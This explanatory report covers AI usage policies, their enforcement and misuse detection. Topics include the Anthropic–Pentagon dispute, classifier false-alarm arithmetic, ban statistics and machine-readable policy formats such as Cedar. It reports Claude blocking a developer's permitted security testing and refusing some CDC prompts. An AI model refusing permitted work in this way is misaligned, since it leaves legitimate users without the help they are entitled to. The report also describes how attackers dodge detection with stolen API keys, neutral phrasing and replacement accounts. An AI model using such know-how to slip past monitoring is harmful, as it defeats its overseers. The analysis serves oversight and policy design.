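Two additions to the agent's job could bring it within Anthropic's high-risk areas. The first is handling claims on the travel insurance that many airlines sell, because an agent that rejects a claim is deciding an insurance matter. The second, less obvious addition is answering the common question of whether the law entitles a passenger to compensation for a delay. The agent may explain what the law provides in general, but telling a particular passenger what she is owed looks like advice on her legal rights, which requires a qualified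 reviewer. An airline could plausibly avoid this requirement by having ordinary code calculate the sum from the length of the delay, so that the model only reports a fixed rule's result, but Anthropic's examples don't settle whether that would be enough.

Whatever its agent does, an airline using Claude must tell passengers they are talking to AI, either in the product's interface or at the start of each chat.

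### What policies looked like in 2024

The best systematic comparison of these policies, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), is now more than two years old. Klyman gathered policies from 30 developers, looking first at each company's terms of service and then at the licence for its main model. Klyman read every policy line by line to list each distinct prohibited use, then reread them all to mark which policies explicitly mentioned each use. This produced a grid of 30 developers by 127 restrictions.

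Anthropic listed 69 of the 127 prohibitions, the most of any developer. OpenAI and Cohere listed 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates listed six. Misinformation and harassment were the most common prohibitions, each appearing in 26 policies, while 21 mentioned child sexual abuse material. Weapons-related content and surveillance were each explicitly prohibited in only seven.

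These counts measure how explicit a policy is, and a short policy can still be strict. All 30 developers banned illegal content, so a company that never mentioned child abuse material still prohibited it. Omissions matter more for lawful uses, which that ban does not cover. For instance, nine start-ups restricted political content such as campaign material, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not.

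Klyman also measured the similarity of each pair of policies as the share of the 127 restrictions on which they agreed. Two policies agree on a restriction if both include it or both omit it, so two very short policies score high largely because they omit the same restrictions. Anthropic's policy scored below 0.6 against those of several other developers whose models AWS distributed, which means it differed from each of them on at least 51 restrictions.

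Companies revealed much more about their rules than about how they enforced them, which Klyman found they rarely explained. Scores from Wang, Huang and colleagues show that disclosure in general was still uneven in 2025.

### How a policy reaches the passenger

A usage policy binds a customer because a contract refers to it. This usually works as it does in OpenAI's *Business terms* (probably an older version), where a company accepts the terms by signing up and the terms incorporate the usage policies. A customer such as an airline therefore agrees to a document that the provider can rewrite. OpenAI announced its latest changes on October 21, giving customers 30 days to check whether their products still complied. Existing agreements continue to apply, so an airline that had negotiated an express permission would keep it.

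Anthropic says its policy applies to end users of products built on Claude, but a passenger who types into an airline's chat window has normally signed no agreement with Anthropic and may not know which model she is using. A company usually can't create a contract with someone just by announcing that its rules apply to her. The airline therefore needs its own terms to bind its passengers, with prohibitions at least as broad as Anthropic's. If a passenger uses the support chat to write phishing emails, Anthropic's practical remedy is against the airline's account, and the airline can enforce its terms against the passenger.

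The airline can also lose legal protection because of its end users. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) protect business customers against certain copyright claims over the model's output, but a customer can lose that protection because of what its end users knew or should have known.

When an airline gets a provider's model through a cloud host, there is another set of rules to reconcile. Klyman noted that hosts' own policies don't match those of the developers whose models they offer. A host could enforce each developer's policy separately, or it could apply the strictest version of every rule to every model. Klyman found little evidence that hosts had used the available tools to enforce policies separately, and the variety among policies made a single strictest standard difficult to apply. A host that republishes a developer's policy also has to keep the copy current. Databricks, which hosts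 other companies' models, has published a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its documentation, and a customer who relied on that copy today would miss the November changes.

More broadly, Klyman criticises these contracts for placing responsibility on people who can't bear it. Companies generally comply because they fear legal trouble, but individual users are unlikely to change their behaviour because of a document they haven't read. A rule against self-harm content makes sense for someone who wants to spread it maliciously, but it is much less useful for a vulnerable person who turns to the model for help.

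A usage policy passed down through intermediaries is weakest when the provider can't see how the end user is using the model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the US military used Claude through partner platforms that had agreed to a special usage policy. Anthropic could not view the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once deployed. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic relied on its customer's promise to comply, and in early 2026 the customer refused to keep making that promise.

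### The dispute with the Department of Defense

Anthropic's policy lets the company sign contracts that tailor its restrictions to the public mission and legal powers of certain government customers. Anthropic must first judge the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. By January 2026, its terms for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, permitted foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

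In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the department that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He presented the limits as a judgment about how the models behave, and repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

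The department held that Congress and the courts set the limits on military action, and that a supplier should not add its own. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no vendor would hold a veto. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting that the department would need to call them in real time to get an exception. If that account is right, the department's objection is serious, since few commanders would accept having to phone a supplier during an operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy itself.

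On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed in March. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), it was the first the government had applied to an American company.

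#### Two statutes and two rulings

The department had made its designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the first designation in March and ruled against the government on August 27. The statute in that case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Before the August ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin found that Anthropic did not have the access it would need to sabotage it.

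Lin also pointed to the government's own conduct. Its threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and breached the statute. She accepted that the department could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

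The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the second designation, which rested on a 2018 procurement-security law. It had refused in April to suspend that designation, citing an active military conflict, and on September 25 it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "had ample support" for finding a national-security risk covered by the law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the judges thought that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that enforces its restrictions in an "honest and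 upfront" way does not pose the kind of risk the law covers.

The built-in restrictions that concern the majority are trained behaviour, which is separate from a usage policy. The concern has some basis, since in 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, while the military had a version made for national-security work. The case for treating the written policy as a risk is weaker, because the department knew exactly what the policy prohibited and Anthropic couldn't enforce it remotely.

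Both rulings can stand, and do for now, because they concern different statutes. Lin's decision removed the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit's leaves Claude excluded from the department's own supply chain. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was likely to appeal Lin's ruling. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

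### Whether companies should decide alone

Klyman's complaint that "developers alone decide what constitutes acceptable use" still applies to both November policies. No legislature approved Anthropic's 11 areas or OpenAI's 12. Some rules also serve the developers' commercial interests. In 2024, 16 of the 30 developers prohibited customers from using their models to build a competing service, and another six banned training other models on their outputs. OpenAI now defends a similar rule on safety grounds, arguing that a model trained on its models' outputs may gain their capabilities without their safeguards. That may be true, but the rule also protects OpenAI from competitors.

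Hegseth put the complaint in more political terms, saying that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made the practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military that depends on a supplier faces uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This argument is strongest when the customer has no other supplier, but Hegseth himself told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors.

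The companies can reply that somebody has to set limits before legislators do, and that developers know most about where their models fail. A supplier can also ordinarily decline work. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic added that the panel's decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, also warns of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

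Leaving the decision to governments has its own risks. Chinese guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, including subversion of state power. Klyman found similar language in the policies of Baidu and DeepSeek, which bar users from generating content that damages the state's honour or undermines its religious policy.

On balance, companies have the better claim to set terms for ordinary customers, who can usually choose another model and are still subject to the law. Their claim to decide exceptions is weaker because outsiders can't see them. Anthropic tailors government contracts "in Anthropic's judgment", and OpenAI approves partners case by case. OpenAI's published limits on domestic surveillance and the use of force resemble the two that Anthropic refused to drop, but a promise to preserve human judgment is looser than a ban on autonomous weapons. The published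 policy also doesn't show what any particular agency has agreed to. The public knows what it does about Claude's military terms largely because the parties went to court. Both companies could publish the prohibitions in their government contracts, with operational details removed, and still write the terms themselves.

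## Detecting misuse and acting on accounts

Both November policies give a provider grounds to close an account, but someone has to notice the breach first. On hosted models, providers rely on software that checks conversations as they happen and on staff who read a small fraction of them. Anthropic (July 2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June, about eight times as many as in the previous six months. The published figures don't show how many of those bans were deserved.

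### From a message to a sanction

Suppose someone asks the airline's support chat for an email that imitates a bank. While the model prepares its reply, one or more classifiers examine the exchange. Such a classifier is a neural guardrail, a check by a trained model that can judge cases no fixed rule covers but can also err. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes its classifiers as Claude models that the company has fine-tuned or given special instructions. Several can run at once, each checking for a different harm.

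Providers also use simpler methods. Anthropic computes digital fingerprints, called hashes, for images that people upload to its own products and compares them with the hashes of known child sexual abuse images. This detects only images already in a database. Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic sent to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes a similar mix, along with blocklists and user reports.

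When a classifier raises an alarm, the provider can immediately block the request or the reply. It needs only the current conversation and doesn't have to store anything afterwards. A block is also a much weaker judgment than a ban. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* that, under Anthropic's policy, a real-time block does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule.

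Some misuse only becomes visible across many conversations. A request for one imitation bank email could be for staff training, but requests for forty, each naming a different bank, would be harder to explain. To see the pattern, the provider needs stored prompts and replies, or at least stored classifier results, linked to an account. Retention periods vary by model, host and contract. AWS may keep traffic to some Claude models for 30 days, which is long enough to catch a fraudster who sends many requests in that time, but perhaps not one who spreads them over several months. A US government agency can also ask Anthropic to preserve particular data for 90 days, although this doesn't oblige the company to disclose it.

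A person may then read the flagged conversations and look for connections to other activity. If the provider finds a breach, it chooses a sanction. OpenAI can warn the user, limit the account or terminate it, and it considers the severity of the violation, any earlier violations and the law. Limiting the airline's account might slow its support desk, while terminating it would shut the desk down until the airline moved to another model.

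A banned user can appeal. The reviewer then needs the evidence behind the ban, so a provider that deletes data quickly makes its mistakes harder to correct. The user needs to know the reasons for the ban, but OpenAI says only that it "may" give them.

Most cases can't go through all of these steps. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans average about 63,000 a day. Spending five minutes on each would take more than 650 reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week, so software almost certainly makes most of the decisions.

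### Why most alerts are false

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alerts when violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of 100 million conversations break the rules, and a classifier catches 95% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. It will flag 950 violations and about 100,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one alert in 100 will be correct.

In general, the share of alerts that are real is

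*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of conversations that break the rules, *r* is the share of violations that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. When *p* is tiny, nearly everything depends on *f*. A perfect *r* would add only 50 real alerts in this example. For half of all alerts to be real, *f* would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 105,000.

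Providers can remove most false alerts with a second check, such as a slower and more capable model that reads each flagged conversation in full. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 855 real and 1,000 false alerts remain. Eight people could read them in a week at ten minutes per alert. The second check would miss another 95 violations, on top of the 50 that the first classifier missed.

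This assumes that the second model doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If security jargon misleads both, the second might keep 20% of the false alerts, and reviewers would have to go through 20,000 harmless conversations to find the same 855 violations.

Looking at whole accounts helps for similar reasons. If errors are independent, an innocent person who has 20 conversations has about a one in 5,000 chance of two or more false flags. But errors often aren't independent. A security engineer who asks the same kind of harmless question every day could trigger the same false alert each time, and would look more suspicious with each one.

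Suspending accounts based only on the number of alerts would penalize large customers. If the airline's agent handled 200,000 conversations a month, the classifier would produce around 200 false alerts even if no passenger misbehaved. A rule that suspended accounts after three alerts would shut down the support desk within a day. The provider therefore has to measure alerts as a share of conversations. The airline also has good reason to run its own checks, because it knows which passenger wrote each message.

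### What the ban figures mean

Anthropic publishes totals for each half-year. The figures below come from Anthropic (February 2025), Anthropic (August 2025), Anthropic (January 2026) and the July 2026 update.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
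| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals, a rate of about 11%. That rate can't be applied to all bans, because more than 96% of banned accounts never appealed. Someone who has lost access to their work by mistake has more reason to appeal than a spammer with many disposable accounts, so the error rate is probably higher among appeals than among bans as a whole.

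Other errors bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Anthropic decides the appeals against its own bans and may wrongly reject some. Many innocent people may give up and open an account elsewhere.

The published numbers are consistent with very different error rates. If everyone who was wrongly banned appealed and won, the error rate was 0.4%. If 2% of those who never appealed were also innocent, another 220,000 bans were wrong and the rate was 2.3%. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), assumed that most people who appeal are serious users. It therefore mistakenly treated the roughly 90% of appeals that failed as evidence of a policy of banning ten thousand innocent users rather than missing one offender. A low success rate would be equally expected if most of the bans were correct.

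A random audit would be a far better way to estimate how many bans are mistaken. If independent reviewers re-examined 2,000 randomly chosen bans and found 40 mistakes, the true rate would probably be between about 1.4% and 2.6%. Anthropic's published totals don't include results from any audit like this.

The company should still worry that reversals rose from 1,700 to 42,000 between the last two periods, and that the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%. Reviewers may have become more generous, but faster banning may also have led to more mistakes.

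#### Why the number rose

Anthropic gives no reason for the eightfold increase, but the most obvious explanation is growth. Its first-half revenue rose 14-fold, from $1.16 billion in 2025 to $16.3 billion in 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*), and bans rose about 16-fold over the same year. The similarity could be a coincidence, because revenue also rises when existing customers spend more, which adds no accounts.

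A change in what Anthropic counts is a weaker explanation. In August 2025, the company described only bans for breaking its usage policy. Its description now also covers bans for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from unsupported regions. But it had already adopted this wider description by January 2026, when it reported only 1.45 million bans.

Bans of suspected minors might account for part of the rise. Anthropic disables accounts that show signs of belonging to someone under 18 and restores them if the user passes an age check (*Age assurance on Claude*). If Anthropic includes these cases in its totals, they could have raised both bans and reversals. Repeat offenders could also inflate the number of bans, since one person who keeps opening new accounts can be banned many times.

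Better detection probably contributed, but the only expansion of Anthropic's systems for finding violations with a known date came in August and September, after the period ended (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth*, 2026). In the same stock-market filing, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules had produced 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, based on the nine-month revenue in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

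Violations in this broad sense are much more common than one in 100,000, so the base-rate problem is worst for rare and serious harms. The revenue estimate also shows how much use takes place before a provider acts, because Anthropic earned this money before it restricted the accounts. Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. Such a company has a financial reason to enforce slowly, although banning accounts on a large scale also protects it from lawsuits and regulators.

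#### What other providers publish

OpenAI's moderation page explains its methods, sanctions and appeals, but gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. Google's threat-intelligence group publishes case studies of attackers who use its Gemini models. These help other companies recognise similar attacks, but they can't show how many accounts a provider closes or how often it is wrong. Anthropic's totals have gaps, but they at least let outsiders notice that something changed in 2026.

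### What attackers did before they lost access

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compares what each one did with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Two-thirds used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 used it for "lateral movement", moving from one machine to another inside a network they had already entered.

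The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. These figures may overstate the trend because Anthropic chose accounts it had enough detail to analyse, and an attacker who hands a long operation to an AI agent leaves more detail than one who asks a few questions.

The study's findings on how to identify dangerous attackers are more useful for detection. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so counting techniques barely separates them. A state-sponsored operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 used 30, about as many as some medium-risk accounts, but it received the maximum risk score because the model carried out most of the attack by itself. A provider has to track actions across many steps to recognise this, and a classifier that judges one message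 at a time will probably miss it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It often leaves out how Anthropic first noticed them. One exception is a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, which was already supplying a radio station with daily content when Anthropic found it through a tip from outside investigators. Anthropic then used what it learned to build automated detection.

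In several of the hacking cases, the attackers had done serious damage before they were detected. Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. They also got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. In one breach, it took about three hours to get from a stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment. A ban the next day would be too late to stop a breach like that, though it could protect later victims.

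Other operations did little harm before Anthropic stopped them. A French advertising agency used Claude to help run about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles and attracted hardly any real readers. Anthropic's investigators connected the sites to a single account through the hosting they shared. But Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they don't show how often it catches an operation early, and they exclude operations it never detected.

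#### Stolen accounts

Attackers avoid detection by opening replacement accounts, hiding their location, describing harmful work in neutral terms, or using someone else's credentials. Stolen credentials are especially awkward for a provider because the misuse appears under an honest customer's name. One ShinyHunters attacker spent about three weeks using a stolen API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's software to the provider. A lone French-speaking activist relied entirely on stolen keys while attacking European political organisations for a month, and got inside at least 14 of the 42 that Anthropic tracked.

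If someone stole the airline's API key and used it to attack a bank, the attack might appear to Anthropic to come from the airline's refund desk. Suspending the key would stop both the attack and the airline's customer service. The airline can reduce the risk by replacing its keys often and looking for traffic that doesn't match its passengers' conversations.

### Access for vetted security professionals

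Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and these testers type many of the same requests as criminals. Classifiers strict enough to stop the criminals will also block the testers. Providers have responded by checking who certain users are and relaxing the safeguards for them. This approach also suits biology, where a vaccine researcher may need details about a pathogen that would help someone else spread it.

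Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers.

| Tier | Main uses | Applicants | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
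| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must also show evidence such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability. A small firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together.

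The usage policy still applies after approval, and Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier. An approved firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients. Anthropic also sets conditions on how members protect their accounts, which makes sense given how often attackers steal keys. Members must currently replace API keys at least every seven days, and Defense Access will stop allowing API keys on December 15.

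Identity checks can't show what someone will do next. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) therefore listed broader reasons for refusing an organisation, including that a government might compel it to share access or that it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. That version also required human review of automated flags by default.

OpenAI's similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who provide more proof that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that individual members need a government ID and, since September 1, a passkey stored on a physical device. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request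 Daybreak Access*, its application page for organisations, that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

### Objections and replies

#### Blocked work

In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in a product he works on. Claude found and fixed one before the safeguards stopped the work, even though Anthropic's policy expressly permits security research on one's own systems. Cornelißen reports that he finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model.

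The developer mainly argues that criminals don't apply for approval. They use models without safeguards, while honest developers have to wait and send in a passport. He is right that blocks hinder defenders and that freely available models weaken the case for blocking. But attackers' behaviour suggests that they still find hosted models more useful. One group that Anthropic tracked attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that was not yet public. The group failed, but it probably wouldn't have gone to that much trouble if a free model were just as good.

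Anthropic now promises a reply within two days for Defense Access, down from seven business days in the earlier October version. Verification can still fail for no apparent reason. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher who already belonged to Anthropic's programme describes passing OpenAI's identity check and being refused anyway. Support staff told him they had no way to escalate the case. This is one person's account, but programmes meant to correct classifiers' mistakes also need a way to correct verification errors.

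#### Privacy

When a provider monitors for misuse, software and sometimes a human reviewer read what people write to a model. Some businesses limit this through zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their conversations. Real-time classifiers can still work under such a contract, but the provider has no stored record to use for detecting patterns or investigating afterwards.

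For that reason, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form, excluded organisations with zero retention from verified access. Anthropic now admits those that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, provided they use the programme internally. So ./techtipsy's complaint that applicants give up their exemptions is no longer true of everyone, though it probably still holds for most small developers. The plan to have customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts is a better compromise, since it preserves the evidence without giving the provider a permanent copy.

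Collecting identity documents raises a separate concern about how the data is handled. Anthropic promises in *Identity verification on Claude* to use verification data only to confirm who someone is. An outside company, Persona, runs the checks, and SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* reports that Persona's own data retention has drawn criticism.

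People also fear losing their accounts if they show an identity document. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from users who had submitted Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), so a rule about where people live would not obviously explain all the bans. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause. If it was, the company should tell users about the restriction before asking for a passport.

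#### Independent research

Verified access is designed for people who use a model to study other software. Even among them, it favours institutions, because an individual can analyse malware under Defense Access but can't get the tier for developing exploits. It does less for researchers who want to test the model's own safeguards, because they try to make the model misbehave and a classifier can't reliably distinguish that from an attack.

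A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as reporting flaws privately and leaving other people's data alone. Software companies have long made such promises to people who report bugs. With a hosted model, researchers also need protection for their accounts, because a ban ends the research even if nobody sues. Anthropic invites users to report safety problems and ways around its safeguards by email, but a reporting address alone doesn't protect the account a researcher used to find them.

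Providers reasonably fear that attackers would claim to be researchers once caught. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September cases boasted of collecting bug-reporting rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also broken into and extorted. A workable safe harbour would have to depend on what someone did. It could cover people who tested only their own accounts and reported their findings within a fixed time, and restore their access if an automated system had already banned them.

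## Writing usage policies in a form software can read

Misuse classifiers estimate whether a conversation breaks a rule, but a program can check some rules without estimating. If a rule depends on whether a passenger has flown any leg of a booking, a program can look that up, provided someone has first written the rule in a form the program can apply. A machine-readable policy is a set of rules written in such a form.

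### What a rule has to state

"Refunds over $50 need approval" is clear enough for an employee, but a program needs more detail:

- who is acting, such as the support agent or a member of staff
- which action they want to take
- what they want to do it to, such as a particular booking
- which conditions must hold
- what anyone has to do before or afterwards
- which rule wins if two rules disagree

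Most rules are permissions, prohibitions or obligations. "The agent may look up bookings" is a permission, "the agent may not cancel a booking after the passenger has flown a leg" is a prohibition, and "after cancelling a booking, the agent must email the passenger a confirmation" is an obligation. Software can enforce a prohibition by blocking the action, but an obligation is broken by inaction, which leaves nothing to block. An obligation therefore needs a deadline and a check that the agent acted by then.

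Rules often conflict, even in small policies. If one rule lets the agent cancel bookings and another forbids it from canceling partly flown ones, both apply to a passenger who has flown one of two legs. The format needs a way to resolve such conflicts, such as always giving prohibitions priority or letting the author rank the rules.

### The main formats

#### Open Digital Rights Language

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a format for stating what people may do with digital content, such as playing a film. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, approved the current version in 2018. In that version, *ODRL Information Model 2.2*, a policy contains permissions, prohibitions and duties, and each can have constraints such as an end date. A permission can depend on a duty, such as paying €5 before playing a song. A prohibition can include a remedy, for example requiring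 a company that indexes a dataset despite a ban to anonymise it.

The policy writer chooses whether permissions or prohibitions take precedence when they conflict. If the writer chooses neither, any conflict voids the entire policy. An airline that forgot this setting could lose its refund rules because two cancellation rules conflict.

Programs called evaluators read ODRL policies and work out whether people have met their terms. W3C required at least two independent implementations of each feature before approving the standard, so working software exists, but its existence doesn't show that any company uses ODRL to control agents. The standard also doesn't specify how to enforce a policy.

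#### Cedar and Rego

Companies use Cedar and Rego in production, mainly to decide which people and programs may access what. Cedar is an open-source language from AWS. Each rule permits or forbids an action under stated conditions, and the language has no loops, which keeps decisions fast and lets other software analyse the rules mathematically. InfoQ (2026) lists Cloudflare and MongoDB among its adopters. AWS has also offered Cedar for agents since March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A policy engine, a program outside the model, checks each tool call against the rules and allows or denies it.

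Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a more general policy engine that also works with tools for running and configuring cloud software, such as Kubernetes and Terraform. Neither language has a built-in way to state an obligation. An author can add a rule that checks whether the agent completed an earlier duty, but has to connect that rule to the duty by hand.

#### Policy Cards

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposed a single file to accompany each deployed agent. The file has ten sections, including rules, duties, logging requirements, performance targets and references to frameworks such as the EU's AI Act. Each rule allows an action, denies it or requires escalation to a person. An exception must name its approver and expire after a set time. A validator checks that the file is complete and consistent, and the agent or a separate program then applies it. Mavračić tested the format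 on invented examples, reported no production use and left translating the cards into Cedar or Rego to future work.

In one example, the paper prints three of the rules that a bank's payments agent uses to allow, escalate or deny a payment. A payment of 500 to a familiar payee, with a low risk score but an unexpected location, satisfies both the allow rule and the escalation rule, and neither takes priority. A payment of 5,000 to the same payee, with nothing suspicious about it, matches none of the three. The rest of the card may cover these cases, but the printed rules alone don't determine what the agent would do.

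#### Deontic policies

Deontic logic is the logic of permission and duty. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a system built on this logic, whose rules can also include dispensations, which release someone from a duty. Policy writers can rank individual rules and specify whose approval counts. Rules can also refer to categories, so a ban on reading health information automatically covers genetic test results if the organisation's list of categories places them under health information.

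In one payments example, an agent may not make a high-value payment by itself. Approval from the treasury overrides the ban, but the agent must then file a report with a US financial-crime agency within 15 days, unless the customer is exempt. The software records each duty and raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline, but it can't make the agent file the report.

AgenticRei is a prototype that reached decisions in under 10 milliseconds, but Joshi and colleagues only simulated the check that an approval was genuine. Their description of the payments policy requires a report only for payments above a reporting threshold, but the printed rule requires one for every payment with treasury approval. The policy also has no rule permitting small, routine payments, so it would block them by default. Specialists made these mistakes in a short demonstration, so an airline should expect to make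 them too.

### The airline's two rules in Cedar

In Cedar, the airline's rules about flown legs and refunds might look like this:

```
// A. The support agent may cancel bookings.
permit (principal == Agent::"support",
        action == Action::"cancel", resource);

// B. Nobody may cancel after the passenger has flown a leg.
forbid (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
unless { context has flown_legs && context.flown_legs == 0 };

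// C. The support agent may refund up to $50,
//    or more if a member of staff approves.
permit (principal == Agent::"support",
        action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount_usd <= 50 || context.staff_approved };
```

The principal is whoever is acting, the resource is the booking, and the context holds facts sent with the request. Rule B first checks that it has received the number of flown legs. If the lookup fails and no number arrives, the rule still blocks the cancellation.

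Cedar denies every request by default. As AWS explains, it allows one only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. Three requests show how this works:

| | Cancel K7Q2M, no legs flown | Cancel M4T9R, one leg flown | Refund $180 for K7Q2M, no approval yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | Permits | Permits | Covers only cancellations |
| Rule B | Does not apply, since flown legs = 0 | Forbids, since flown legs = 1 | Covers only cancellations |
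| Rule C | Covers only refunds | Covers only refunds | Does not permit: 180 is more than 50, and nobody has approved |
| Decision | Allow | Deny, because a forbid rule matches | Deny, because no permit rule matches |

The airline wants a person to decide on the $180 refund, but Cedar can only allow or deny a request. The airline's own code therefore has to recognise this kind of denial, send the request to staff and resubmit it with the approval attached. A Policy Card could state the escalation directly.

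#### Where the facts come from

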